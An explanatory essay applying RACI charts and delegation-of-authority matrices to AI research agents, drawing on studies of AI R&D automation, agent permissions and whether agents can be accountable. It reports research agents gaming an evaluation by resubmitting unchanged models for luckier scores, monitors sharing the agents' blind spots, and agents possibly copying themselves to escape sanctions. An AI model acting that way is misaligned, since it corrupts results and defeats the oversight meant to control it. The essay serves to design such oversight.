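# Delegation-of-authority matrices and RACI charts for AI research agents

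## RACI charts, delegation-of-authority matrices and AI research agents

A RACI chart is a table that lists tasks against the people involved, with a letter in each cell for that person's role in the task. A delegation-of-authority matrix is a table of who may approve which kinds of decision, and up to what limit. Organisations use both to settle in advance who does what and who has the final say, which avoids arguments when a deadline is close or a payment is due. Until recently, every party in these tables was a person or a group of people. Some are now AI research agents, which are AI systems that use tools to plan and carry out research steps such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Much of that research is about AI itself. Including agents raises new questions for managers, starting with whether an agent can be accountable for anything, which is disputed.

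### The RACI chart

RACI stands for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The responsible people do the work, and several people can share that role. The accountable person answers for the outcome, which means making sure the work can start, assigning it and approving what is delivered. The consulted people give their opinions and get a reply. The informed people only receive updates, often not until the work is finished.

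Many project managers add a rule that each row must have exactly one A. If two people are accountable, each can assume the other checked, and nobody in the row can settle a disagreement between them. The rule doesn't restrict the other letters, and one person may hold both the R and the A.

Take an invented team that wants to know whether a small language model gets better when the team removes near-duplicate documents from its training data. The plan is to train two models, one on the full data and one on the cleaned data, and compare them. The team's chart might look like this:

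| Task | Research lead | Research engineer | Statistician | Computing manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the experiment | A | R | C | I |
| Train the two models | I | A, R | | C |
| Write up the results | A | R | C | I |

In the first row, the engineer drafts the design, consults the statistician, and tells the computing manager what is coming. Suppose the design is bad because the cleaned dataset is also much smaller, so the comparison mixes the effects of cleaning and size. The lead answers for that, not the engineer or the statistician. In the second row, the engineer both trains the models and answers for the training instead of the lead. She has to talk to the computing manager first because he knows when the machines are free.

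Project managers also call the tool a responsibility assignment matrix or a linear responsibility chart. It is unclear who coined the acronym. The general form was established by 2000 at the latest, when the Project Management Institute's guide to the field included a five-letter relative: participant, accountable, review required, input required, sign-off required. Among the many other variants, RASCI adds a support role, and CAIRO adds "omitted", for people whom the team deliberately leaves out. RACI-VSL adds a verifier and a signatory, and DACI replaces "responsible" with a driver, who pushes the work along, and approvers. Most of these changes either divide the work more finely or try to specify who approves it, which is the plain RACI chart's weakest point.

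### The delegation-of-authority matrix

The delegation-of-authority matrix belongs to corporate governance and financial control more than to project management. A company's board holds the power to commit the company's money, it cannot sign every order itself, and so it hands parts of that power down in writing. It is hard to point to a first example. The basic form is simple enough, though. Each row is a kind of commitment, each column is a role, and each cell holds the largest commitment of that kind that the role may approve. For the same invented laboratory:

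| Commitment | Research engineer | Research lead | Head of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, per order | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Data licence, per contract | None | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Outside contractor, per contract | None | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Decisions above the limits in the last column go to the chief executive or the board. The limits depend on the kind of decision as well as its size. For example, the engineer can order $4,000 of computing without asking anybody, but she cannot sign a $4,000 data licence because it includes legal terms, which the laboratory leaves to the lead.

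A RACI chart shows who takes part in the work and in what role, while a delegation-of-authority matrix shows who has the power to approve things and the limits on that power. People mix them up, and the two tables do look alike. In the examples above, the research lead is accountable for the design of the experiment, which calls for $80,000 of computing in one order. She will answer for the result, but she cannot approve the order because her limit is $50,000. The head of research can approve it, but he does not appear in the team's RACI chart. The spending table, in turn, would not show a newcomer whom to ask about the statistics.

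The letter A causes most of the trouble, because some versions of the chart define the accountable person as the approver and others as the one who takes the blame, and neither definition limits that person's authority. The letter C can also cause trouble when a department that should give advice comes to expect a veto. In *Using RACI to Clarify Authority in Organizations*, a conversation between two consultants published by Blaylock Advising, one says that project managers get stuck because department heads all want sign-off power. Her remedy is for someone higher up to rule, for example, that the compliance department will be consulted but does not have to approve. The chart only records such decisions about authority.

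Two consulting firms have offered replacements for RACI that focus on who decides. Bain & Company's RAPID has five roles: recommend, agree, perform, input and decide. *Who Has the D?* (Rogers and Blenko, 2006) explains that those who "agree" can veto a proposal, those who give input cannot, and one person, who "has the D", settles any deadlock and commits the organisation. McKinsey's DARE stands for deciders, advisors, recommenders and execution stakeholders. McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* gives only deciders a vote and says advisors may not hold up a decision by demanding more data or debate.

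For work with AI agents, it is convenient to combine the RACI chart and the delegation-of-authority matrix into one table, referred to below as the matrix. Its rows are decisions, its columns are parties, and each cell gives a role and, where needed, a limit. Each row covers a decision right, which is the recognised power to make, approve or veto one kind of decision. No AI laboratory appears to have published a full matrix of this kind for its research agents.

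### Whether such charts improve decisions

The best-known evidence comes from firms that sell the advice. Rogers and Blenko were both partners at Bain when they wrote their *Harvard Business Review* article, and RAPID is a registered trademark of the firm. They surveyed executives at 350 global companies, and 15% said their organisation helped the business outperform its competitors. The article attributes these top performers' success to the quality, speed and execution of their decisions. Bain & Company's *Who has the "D"?*, a short summary of the same work, instead reports that only about 15% of companies "practice effective decision making". This is a different finding, because an executive who thinks her organisation helps the business win may have its factories or sales force in mind. Under either wording, the survey collected opinions at one moment and didn't compare companies that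 wrote down their decision roles with companies that didn't.

The article gives more telling figures from a single carmaker, which Noise Between Stations' *A Recipe for a Decision-Making Bottleneck* reproduces. Bain asked product developers and marketers who had the right to decide which features would be standard on new models. Of the developers, 64% said that they did, and 83% of the marketers claimed the same right. On colours, 77% of developers and 61% of marketers claimed the decision. The new models were late, "not surprisingly" according to the article. This is decent evidence that two departments can each believe they own the same decision. It is weaker evidence that the confusion caused the delay, and it isn't evidence that a chart would have helped, because the figures don't cover any attempt to fix the problem.

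The company cases do describe a remedy, but they don't isolate its effect. When Martin Broughton took over British American Tobacco in 1993, four regional units ran themselves and chose their own suppliers. He gave a global team the authority to pick suppliers and negotiate prices for bulk tobacco and some packaging. The regional teams gave input and had to carry out the global team's decisions, but they still decided on materials without economies of scale, such as mentholated filters for North America. Rogers and Blenko report nearly ten years of growth well above that of competitors. But Broughton both clarified who decided and moved the decisions to headquarters, where the company could buy in bulk, so we can't tell from this case how much the clarity contributed.

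Wyeth, a drug company, is the other long case. It had to decide quickly on a new plant near Dublin for the arthritis drug Enbrel, but information reached senior executives slowly through overlapping committees. It still went from a first look to implementation in six months. According to the article, the executives realised partway through that they needed a better system, and the head of the biotech division then got the final say on many later decisions about the drug. So at least part of the speed came before the new roles. Rogers and Blenko acknowledge that RAPID is no panacea, that an indecisive decider can ruin any system, and that a process with too many rules can collapse under its own weight.

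McKinsey's criticism of RACI is blunter and has even less data behind it. The article says that RACI "often makes things worse" and gives four reasons. Too many people end up with a vote or a veto. The chart doesn't specify when each person should give input or what kind. Junior staff who are delegated a decision don't feel free to make it without the backing of everyone consulted, so they send it back up. Meetings multiply because nobody knows whether an item is there for a decision, a discussion or information. All four reasons are plausible, but the article's only figure is that 80% of organisations report struggles with decision making. That figure comes from a study the article doesn't name, and it covers organisations in general, not specifically those that use RACI. McKinsey, which has an interest in the result, doesn't test DARE against RACI either.

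An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership defends the charts, arguing that they are not flawed and that people misunderstand them, misuse them or leave them disconnected from how they really behave. Its first example is a team that assigns roles before agreeing on goals, so the discussion becomes a turf war. This may well be right, but this defence can excuse almost any failure, and a tool that most teams misuse has a practical problem even if its logic is sound.

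These sources make a good case that unclear decision rights are a real and sometimes expensive problem, but they don't show how much a chart would help. A better test would give a chart to some teams and not to similar ones, then compare how long decisions took and how often people had to reverse them. Neither Bain nor McKinsey reports such a test in these articles.

### What AI research agents do now

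A row that names an AI agent is worth writing only if agents do enough of the work. Some evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But reproducing a finished paper is very different from running a laboratory's daily research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have automated the real work, and they propose other metrics. Access is a problem, because evidence from inside the companies comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report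 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The most detailed release so far is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It includes a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the main levels, and the right-hand column below applies them to the invented experiment on duplicate documents.

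| Level | Who does what | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI involvement | The engineer writes every script herself |
| AL1 and AL2 | AI assists, to a lesser degree than at AL3 | The AI suggests a line or explains an error |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI performs large portions of the task under close human direction | The AI writes the filter and then the training script, and she directs each step |
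| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | She asks whether removing duplicates helps, and supervises while the AI finds out |
| AL5 | AI operates fully autonomously, with no human in the loop | The AI notices the duplicates, devises and tests a filter, and puts it into use |

On this scale, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The 90% includes the 26%, so about two-thirds of the work was at AL3, with a person directing closely. Press reports have obscured this overlap. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says Claude "also collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work, which sounds like a separate quantity.

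*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how the index was built. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and identified about 15,000 tasks in model development. It sorted these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation. This is much broader evidence than a handful of anecdotes, but a Claude model was rating Claude's role using evidence Claude had gathered, and models from the same family may well share blind spots. It isn't obvious whether errors would make the figure too high or too low. The rise from under 1% to 26% is large enough that it probably reflects some real change, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

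An automation level is also much closer to a letter in a RACI chart than to a line in a delegation-of-authority matrix, because it describes who does the work. A task at AL4 has a human supervisor, but the level doesn't specify whether the agent could order more computing power, change the question halfway or drop a failed run from the write-up without asking her. Two laboratories could both report 26% and give their agents very different powers. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. It published separate figures on how software and staff monitor its agents, but none of the three sets of measurements in the release lists what an agent may approve.

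August's 26% seems to be the latest value of the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a newer outside check on the general picture. Anthropic gave METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, internal data and interviews with staff. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the assessment's conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thinks the use of AI in research likely accounts for most of the speedup. Staff told METR that the gain comes mainly from AI assistance and not from fully autonomous work, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work will matter more soon. This fits the index,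 which has a large AL3 share and an empty top level.

METR's check also has a serious gap, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, said that many of its conclusions matched his own, and promised an analysis by the company in the following weeks.

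Anthropic published another study, this one of its own workforce, in October 2026. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the combined working hours of Anthropic's agents passed those of its human staff in March 2026, and that by August the agents employees personally direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. A Russian news report, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), cautions that these hours measure computation and tool use, not necessarily useful work. The study drew on personnel data, usage statistics, surveys and 17 interviews. It was not an experiment, and the company was growing quickly and reorganising at the same time.

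One of its figures is that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, which could be an instruction, a decision, feedback or an approval. The press accounts don't break this down by type. A new matrix that gave agents wider authority would save a lot of time if they were mostly waiting for approvals, though humans would lose some control. It would change very little if they were mostly waiting to be told what to do next.

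## Dividing a research project into decisions

Anthropic could only sort its agents' waiting time into approvals and instructions if it had a list of the decisions that come up in research. The rows of the matrix are such a list. They should describe decisions, such as "launch a run above 500 GPU-hours", and not activities, such as "run experiments". (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour.)

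### Decisions and activities

If a row reads "run experiments" and the cell allows an agent to do it, the agent may test a script for ten minutes on one processor, but it may also book 2,000 GPU-hours, cancel a stalled run, or repeat a run because the first result was disappointing. The ten-minute test does almost no harm if it goes wrong, but the big run could use up a month's budget, and repeating runs until one looks good can produce a false finding. One letter in one cell can't set the right level of authority for all of these. "Launch a run above 500 GPU-hours" is a better row because it covers a single choice that someone can approve or reject.

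Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the source of the automation scale in Anthropic's index, is a good example of a list of activities. It divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks in six categories. One group, monitoring runs, involves watching training in progress, catching problems and restoring the run. That describes a job well but is too broad for a matrix, because restoring a run might mean restarting one machine or discarding two days of training, and a laboratory may want different people to decide on each.

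Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. For a matrix, it is better to split a task when the laboratory would want a different approver or limit for each part. The two tests can give different results. An agent may be equally good at launching small and large runs, but the large ones still need their own row because a mistake in one costs more.

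A research project could also be divided into units larger than a decision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that researchers explain their work to independent auditors without help from AI, and that development stops if they can't. The auditors would examine "contributions", pieces of work that a person or team answers for and that change the organisation's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment and its conclusion. A contribution can be any size, so it may include hundreds of agent runs.

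The contribution is a suitable unit for accountability, because nobody can say much about hundreds of runs one at a time. It is less useful for permissions, because the agents have already used the computing time when a finished contribution is ready to examine. A laboratory can use both units by making decisions the rows of the matrix and requiring people to be able to explain the contributions.

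### The four steps of a decision

Even a single decision involves several acts, and different parties can perform them. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide the process into four steps, which would look like this for a large training run:

- **Initiation** is generating a proposal. An agent asks for 2,000 GPU-hours to train a model.
- **Ratification** is choosing which proposals go ahead. The head of research approves the request.
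- **Implementation** is carrying out the approved decision. The agent launches the run and keeps it going.
- **Monitoring** is measuring how well the decision makers did and rewarding them accordingly. The head of research compares the result with the agent's forecast and decides how closely to check its next request.

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation together as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They hypothesise that when decision makers don't bear much of the financial consequences, organisations survive in part by giving management and control to different people. In a large company, for example, managers make the decisions but shareholders bear the profits and losses. Contracts are costly to write and enforce, so a manager has some freedom to spend the company's money in ways that suit him. If he also approves his own proposals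 and evaluates his own results, there is little to stop him. Auditors apply the same idea when they recommend that a clerk who sends out bills should not also receive or record the payments.

Separating the management of decisions from their control still allows the same person to propose one decision and approve another, as long as nobody has exclusive rights over both functions for the same decision.

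Separating the steps isn't always worthwhile. In a small firm where one or two people know everything relevant, an outside approver would slow decisions down and know less than the proposer. Fama and Jensen argue that such firms can combine all four steps efficiently if the people who decide also own the business, because they then bear the losses from their own bad decisions. As evidence, they compare corporations, professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits, which use similar boards and hierarchies to separate the steps. This fits the theory, but successful organisations share many features, so it doesn't establish that they survived because of the separation.

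In the article, "agent" means a human decision maker, but the argument applies fairly well to AI agents. An AI agent doesn't lose money when a run fails, and a laboratory can't adopt the small firm's solution of making it a part-owner. The drawbacks of separation apply too. After two days on an experiment, an agent's logs contain many details that a human approver would need time to absorb. For a ten-minute test, the approver's time could easily cost more than the test. It seems reasonable to let agents approve their own cheap, reversible steps, with a person checking a sample afterwards, and to keep the separation for decisions that are expensive or hard to undo.

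### The steps in AI research

Chan and colleagues describe AI research in four stages: generating and prioritising ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and collecting data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Each stage is an activity that involves many decisions, and each decision has its own four steps.

In another invented project, AI research agents test a training method meant to make a mid-sized language model less sycophantic. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's stated belief even when it is false. For example, it correctly answers that 7 times 8 is 56, then apologises and agrees when the user objects that it is 54. The table shows one typical decision from each stage.

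| Stage | Initiation | Ratification | Implementation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Propose several training methods | Pick one to test | Write the project plan | Compare past picks with how they turned out |
| Design | Propose a dataset and tests | Approve the design | Build the dataset, write the code | Check the work against the design |
| Running | Request a training run | Approve the request | Launch the run, repair failures | Compare cost and output with the request |
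| Analysis | Propose a conclusion | Accept it as the project's finding | Write it up | Repeat the analysis and look for errors |

The word "monitoring" can cause confusion. Engineers use it to mean watching a training run for signs of failure, which is part of implementation in Fama and Jensen's scheme. An agent that watches its own run is therefore not providing independent control over it.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a real project similar to the invented one. Agents searched for training methods to reduce sycophancy and nine other kinds of bad behaviour in small models. People chose the behaviours and the benchmarks. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed methods and wrote the code. A monitor running on the same model read the code and approved it only if it met three rules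 about the training data, one of which banned the use of benchmark data. After approval, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate evaluator scored it. Approval applied to the exact code, so any edit required a new approval.

The agents therefore handled initiation and implementation, and separate software handled ratification and much of the monitoring. This worked reasonably well on problems where success is easy to score. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. A check after the runs flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and none of those was reported as a method. But the agents and the model that confirmed the cheating cases were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots.

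The cheating also shows how an activity that sounds harmless, such as "evaluate the model", can hide a decision, in this case whether to score the same model twice. In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would give it a higher score. The monitor's three rules covered where the training data came from, not repeat submissions.

### Two proposals for recording AI involvement

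Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, two of which bear directly on the matrix. The more relevant is metric 14, the AI permission list. A company would report which actions its AI systems may take, how much human review or approval each action needs by default, and any important exceptions. The suggested actions include changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive systems or data.

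They rate the feasibility of the list as moderate to high, because a company that uses agents for research has to make these choices anyway and only needs to document them systematically. They also give three limitations:

- Written permissions may not match practice. Managers may grant exceptions easily, or approve requests without really looking.
- The actions must be specific enough to mean something, but ideally general enough to compare companies with different infrastructure.
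- The list doesn't account for reliability. If AI systems make far fewer mistakes than people, the same permission may call for less oversight.

The list is also moderately to highly sensitive, since a detailed version could reveal security weaknesses. High-level summaries, such as a statement that AI systems cannot change production code on their own, would be safer to share. Companies would still have to define the actions, collect permissions from their teams and update the list regularly.

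A permission list contains most of the information in a delegation-of-authority matrix, but lacks some detail. "Human approval required" doesn't specify whether the engineer or the head of research has to approve. "Start training runs" has no upper limit, so a company would have to add one or split the action by size.

The other proposal, metric 7, concerns practice instead of policy. It is a survey of how AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up training runs, dividing computing power among teams, and deploying models. For each decision or category of decision, researchers would tick every statement that applies:

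- AI generated the initial options that people chose from.
- AI provided analysis that informed the decision.
- AI drafted the memos or documentation.
- People adopted AI recommendations without significant changes.
- AI flagged risks or concerns that changed the decision.

They would also rate how crucial the AI's involvement was and describe how people oversaw it. Some of these answers correspond to Fama and Jensen's steps. An AI system that generates the options is initiating the decision. If people regularly adopt its recommendations unchanged, it may be close to ratifying the decision too, even though a person signs.

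Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate. Collecting answers is fairly easy, and a company could attach the questions to existing approvals, such as the sign-off for a training run. It is harder to define which decisions count as high-stakes and how to assess the AI's part in them. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate the AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. Its sensitivity is high because it could expose a company's internal decision-making and strategy. The paper's recommendations list the survey among the "most feasible starting points" for tracking oversight, despite its lower rating. The permission list looks like a better starting point because the company could pick out the high-stakes actions from it.

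Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI has since released measurements similar to Anthropic's, including how often people had to intervene in agents' tasks. Neither company has proposed a level at which these measurements would trigger limits on its agents.

### The rows of the example project

The rows for the sycophancy project might look like this. The project and the 500 GPU-hour threshold are invented, and a real laboratory might need more or fewer rows.

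| | Decision | Stage | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the question and the evaluation that will answer it | Ideas | The project measures something that doesn't matter |
| 2 | Pick a training method to test | Ideas | The team overlooks a better method |
| 3 | Change the evaluation | Design | The target moves to suit the results |
| 4 | Add a source of training data | Design | Test questions leak into the training data |
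| 5 | Merge code into the shared codebase | Design | Other teams' runs break |
| 6 | Launch a run of up to 500 GPU-hours | Running | The project wastes a little computing time |
| 7 | Launch a run above 500 GPU-hours | Running | The project uses up its budget, and others have to wait |
| 8 | Leave a run out of the analysis | Analysis | Failures disappear and the method looks better than it is |
| 9 | Accept a conclusion | Analysis | Other researchers build on a false finding |
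| 10 | Stop the project | Any | The team drops a good method, or keeps paying for a bad one |
| 11 | Share the result outside the team | After analysis | The team has to retract it, or gives away a secret |

Rows 6 and 7 are the same activity and differ only in the size of the run. Row 5 might involve changing a single line, but that change could affect people who have never heard of the project. So the amount of work a decision involves is a poor guide to whether it deserves a row.

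Row 10, the decision to stop, is easy to forget because a project continues by default. If nobody is assigned that decision, the agents can keep launching small runs under row 6 for weeks, each acceptable on its own. A cap on the total would help with the cost, but someone would still have to decide whether the question was worth pursuing.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on how to treat rows 1 and 2. They compared 30 agent runs that started from experienced researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. This suggests that a laboratory would lose little by letting agents pick the method, at least on problems like these. The comparison provides no evidence for letting agents choose the question or the evaluation, because people had already set both for all 60 runs.

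### Small choices that settle the conclusion

Row 3 is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose the agents test the model by disagreeing with its correct answers. Before training, the model gives in completely in 30% of cases and hedges in another 10%, for example by replying that the user may have a point. After training, it gives in completely in 22% of cases and hedges in 20%. If only giving in completely counts as sycophancy, the rate has fallen from 30% to 22% and the method works. If hedging counts too, the rate has risen from 40% to 42% and the method has failed. The conclusion depends on one line in a scoring script, which an agent could easily write without treating it as a decision.

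The way in which researchers combine several tests matters just as much. Chen and colleagues scored each benchmark by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, multiplying the *n* fractions together and taking the *n*th root. If method A closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, while method B closes 30% on all three, A has the higher ordinary average (40% to 30%). B has the higher geometric mean (30% to zero), because a single zero makes the whole product zero. The researchers chose the geometric mean because they wanted methods that improved every benchmark. That was sensible, but someone with different aims could defend the ordinary average.

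*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even research tasks that seem to have clear criteria for success contain many judgement calls about details. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. These choices affect larger judgements, such as whether the experiment was valid.

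Approving the final report is a weak safeguard. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data to answer the same question, in fields from political science to biology. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs, yet 86% of their reports passed an independent methodological review by AI, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found that independent agent runs often disagreed about whether the data supported a hypothesis. Most of this work concerns the analysis of existing datasets, and standard AI benchmarks leave less room for choice. The sycophancy project still has much of the same freedom, because testing how a model responds to disagreement requires someone to choose the wording of the prompts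 and the rules for classifying replies.

The low cost of running trials makes this worse. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that experiments on AI agents can have thousands of defensible set-ups, and that another trial may take seconds and cost cents. In research with human participants, the expense of recruiting people limits how many versions researchers can try.

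One remedy is to make the choice before anyone has seen a result. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent had to write a short paper about its method before training, and the software locked the text so the agent couldn't revise its reasoning afterwards. The sycophancy project could lock its scoring rules in the same way, including those for hedged replies. Any later change would fall under row 3. Locking the rules prevents changes made to suit the results, but the original rules could still be bad, which is one reason row 1 includes the evaluation.

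A separate row for every scoring choice would make the matrix unusable. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a way to find the choices that affect a study's conclusions. After a pilot in which 150 coding agents failed to converge on one analysis, agents listed the defensible choices in ten published studies, ran the alternatives and checked the output. Some conclusions became stronger, some became difficult to sustain, and others depended on particular choices. In the sycophancy project, an agent could score the stored replies under both definitions and bring the question to a person only if the results disagreed. Rescoring takes little compute, but retraining the model for every possible choice of data would take a lot. The approach also can't catch an alternative that no agent lists.

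Some decisions are never made at a single moment. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the proposed methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. No one had ruled out the alternatives. The agents had read the same literature and could see each other's results, and they kept making similar proposals. This may not have done any harm, because a run that required more novel methods against sycophancy did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse in a separate behavioural audit. Still, approving proposals one at a time under row 2 wouldn't have revealed the pattern. A laboratory that wanted a broader search would need another row, perhaps for deciding after every 50 proposals whether to continue with the same kind of method.

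## Which roles an AI agent can hold

Once a laboratory has listed its decisions, it has to assign roles for them, including roles for its agents. An agent can be responsible, consulted or informed without much difficulty. People dispute whether it can be accountable, partly because they disagree about agents and partly because they use "accountable" in different ways.

### Informed, consulted and responsible

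A party marked "I" (informed) has to be told about a decision and still know about it when doing work it affects. An email is usually enough for a person, but an agent starting a new session has only its training, its instructions and the files it opens. If the research lead changes the scoring rules on Tuesday and nobody updates the instructions, an agent that starts a new session on Wednesday will apply the old rules. Marking an agent "I" therefore also creates work for whoever maintains its instructions.

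A consulted party has to give a useful opinion before the decision. Agents can do this with little effort, for example by checking whether a proposed dataset contains any of the test questions. But ten copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so consulting them is less informative than consulting ten colleagues. People may also follow an agent's advice so regularly that the agent effectively makes the decision, even if the chart lists it only as consulted (C).

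A responsible party must be able to do the work and have access to the right tools. Software development offers some evidence about which work people would give to agents. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) applied RACI to the 2025 work of four experienced programmers who had adopted coding agents early, using their blog posts, technical articles and a recorded coding session. The programmers were responsible for nearly all the tasks, agents for a few, and both together for a few others, such as understanding unfamiliar code. The programmers consulted their agents and took care to keep them informed, but none treated an agent as accountable.

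The researchers followed this with a survey in August and September 2026. Of the 413 people who answered at least one question, they kept 242, leaving out those who answered fewer than 10 of the 19 main questions, gave the same answer throughout or failed an attention check. The main questions asked who should do each of 19 tasks. This is how the 171 regular users of coding agents divided six of them:

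| Task | Only or mainly the human | About equally | Only or mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Decide what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Define what counts as evidence that a change works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Review a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Write the code and check it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Build throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

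These developers mostly gave agents work that a person or a test can check afterwards, and kept for themselves the decisions about its purpose and what counts as success. The 69 non-users ranked the tasks in a similar order but would give agents much less to do. Only 21% wanted an agent to do most of the coding and testing.

The percentages are rough, as Ververs and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of the respondents who named a country worked in Germany, although the others gave similar answers. A bigger problem for a laboratory is that the survey is weaker evidence for letting agents analyse results than for letting them write code, because a false finding can look exactly like a true one, whereas broken software often fails visibly.

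Most respondents, 90% of users and 94% of non-users, agreed that a developer whose agent writes defective code should be just as accountable as if they had written it themselves. The question didn't cover whether the agent could be accountable too.

### The argument that an agent cannot be accountable

*Follow the Norm* (2026) uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which a party must explain and justify its conduct to a "forum" that can ask questions and pass judgement. For a research lead, the forum might be the head of research. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adds that the forum must be able to impose sanctions. He thinks much of today's AI fails this test because people can't question it, discuss its answers or sanction it.

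The argument against giving an agent an A has four premises:

1. An accountable party must be open to sanctions, and an agent has nothing to lose.
2. It must be able to compensate for damage, and an agent owns nothing.
3. It must be able to explain its decisions, and an agent's explanations are unreliable.
4. It must still exist as the same party when the questions come, and an agent may be gone within the hour.

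Any one of these would be enough if it were true.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that agents can be sanctioned. An authority could cut an agent off from communication networks, make it pay for its computing, or give it a bank account that stops working when the money runs out. Similarly, a laboratory could lower an agent's limit from 500 GPU-hours to 50 after a wasteful run, which would contain further damage. It is less clear that the prospect of a lower limit would make the agent more careful beforehand, which is much of the reason for sanctioning a person. Engineers could also retrain the agent or rewrite its instructions, but that is more like repairing a machine than punishing someone.

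The same paper suggests that the law could require agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover compensation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a related proposal, the "Algorithmic Corporation", which would group all of one user's agents into a body that can sign contracts and spend money. Agents lack property because of present law and banking, which could change. Compensation is also a poor test of accountability within an organisation. A research lead who wastes $80,000 of computing is still accountable for it, even though she rarely pays it back. Outsiders who lose money can seek compensation from the company. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) mentions a legal precedent in which a company was liable for its chatbot's advice.

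The premise about explanations is better founded. Some common interpretability methods highlight the parts of the input that most affected a model's output. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), such methods can't explain why an agent took a particular step in a long task, because the cause may lie anywhere in the steps before it. An agent will answer questions about its decision, but the answer may not match what produced the decision. People also misremember and rationalise, but with an agent, an engineer can restart it from the same point, change one thing, and see whether it makes the same choice. This helps the laboratory investigate, but it doesn't mean the head of research can rely on the agent's own explanation.

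Persistence is the hardest problem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that an agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" close an indebted firm and open another. People can't do this as easily because their bodies and relationships are hard to change. The Algorithmic Corporation would address this by treating a group of agents as one entity, but it would also tie that entity to a human with a unique ID, who would answer for the agents' behaviour. Funds and insurance also need a person or company to put up the money. In each case, that person or company is a better candidate for the A than the agent.

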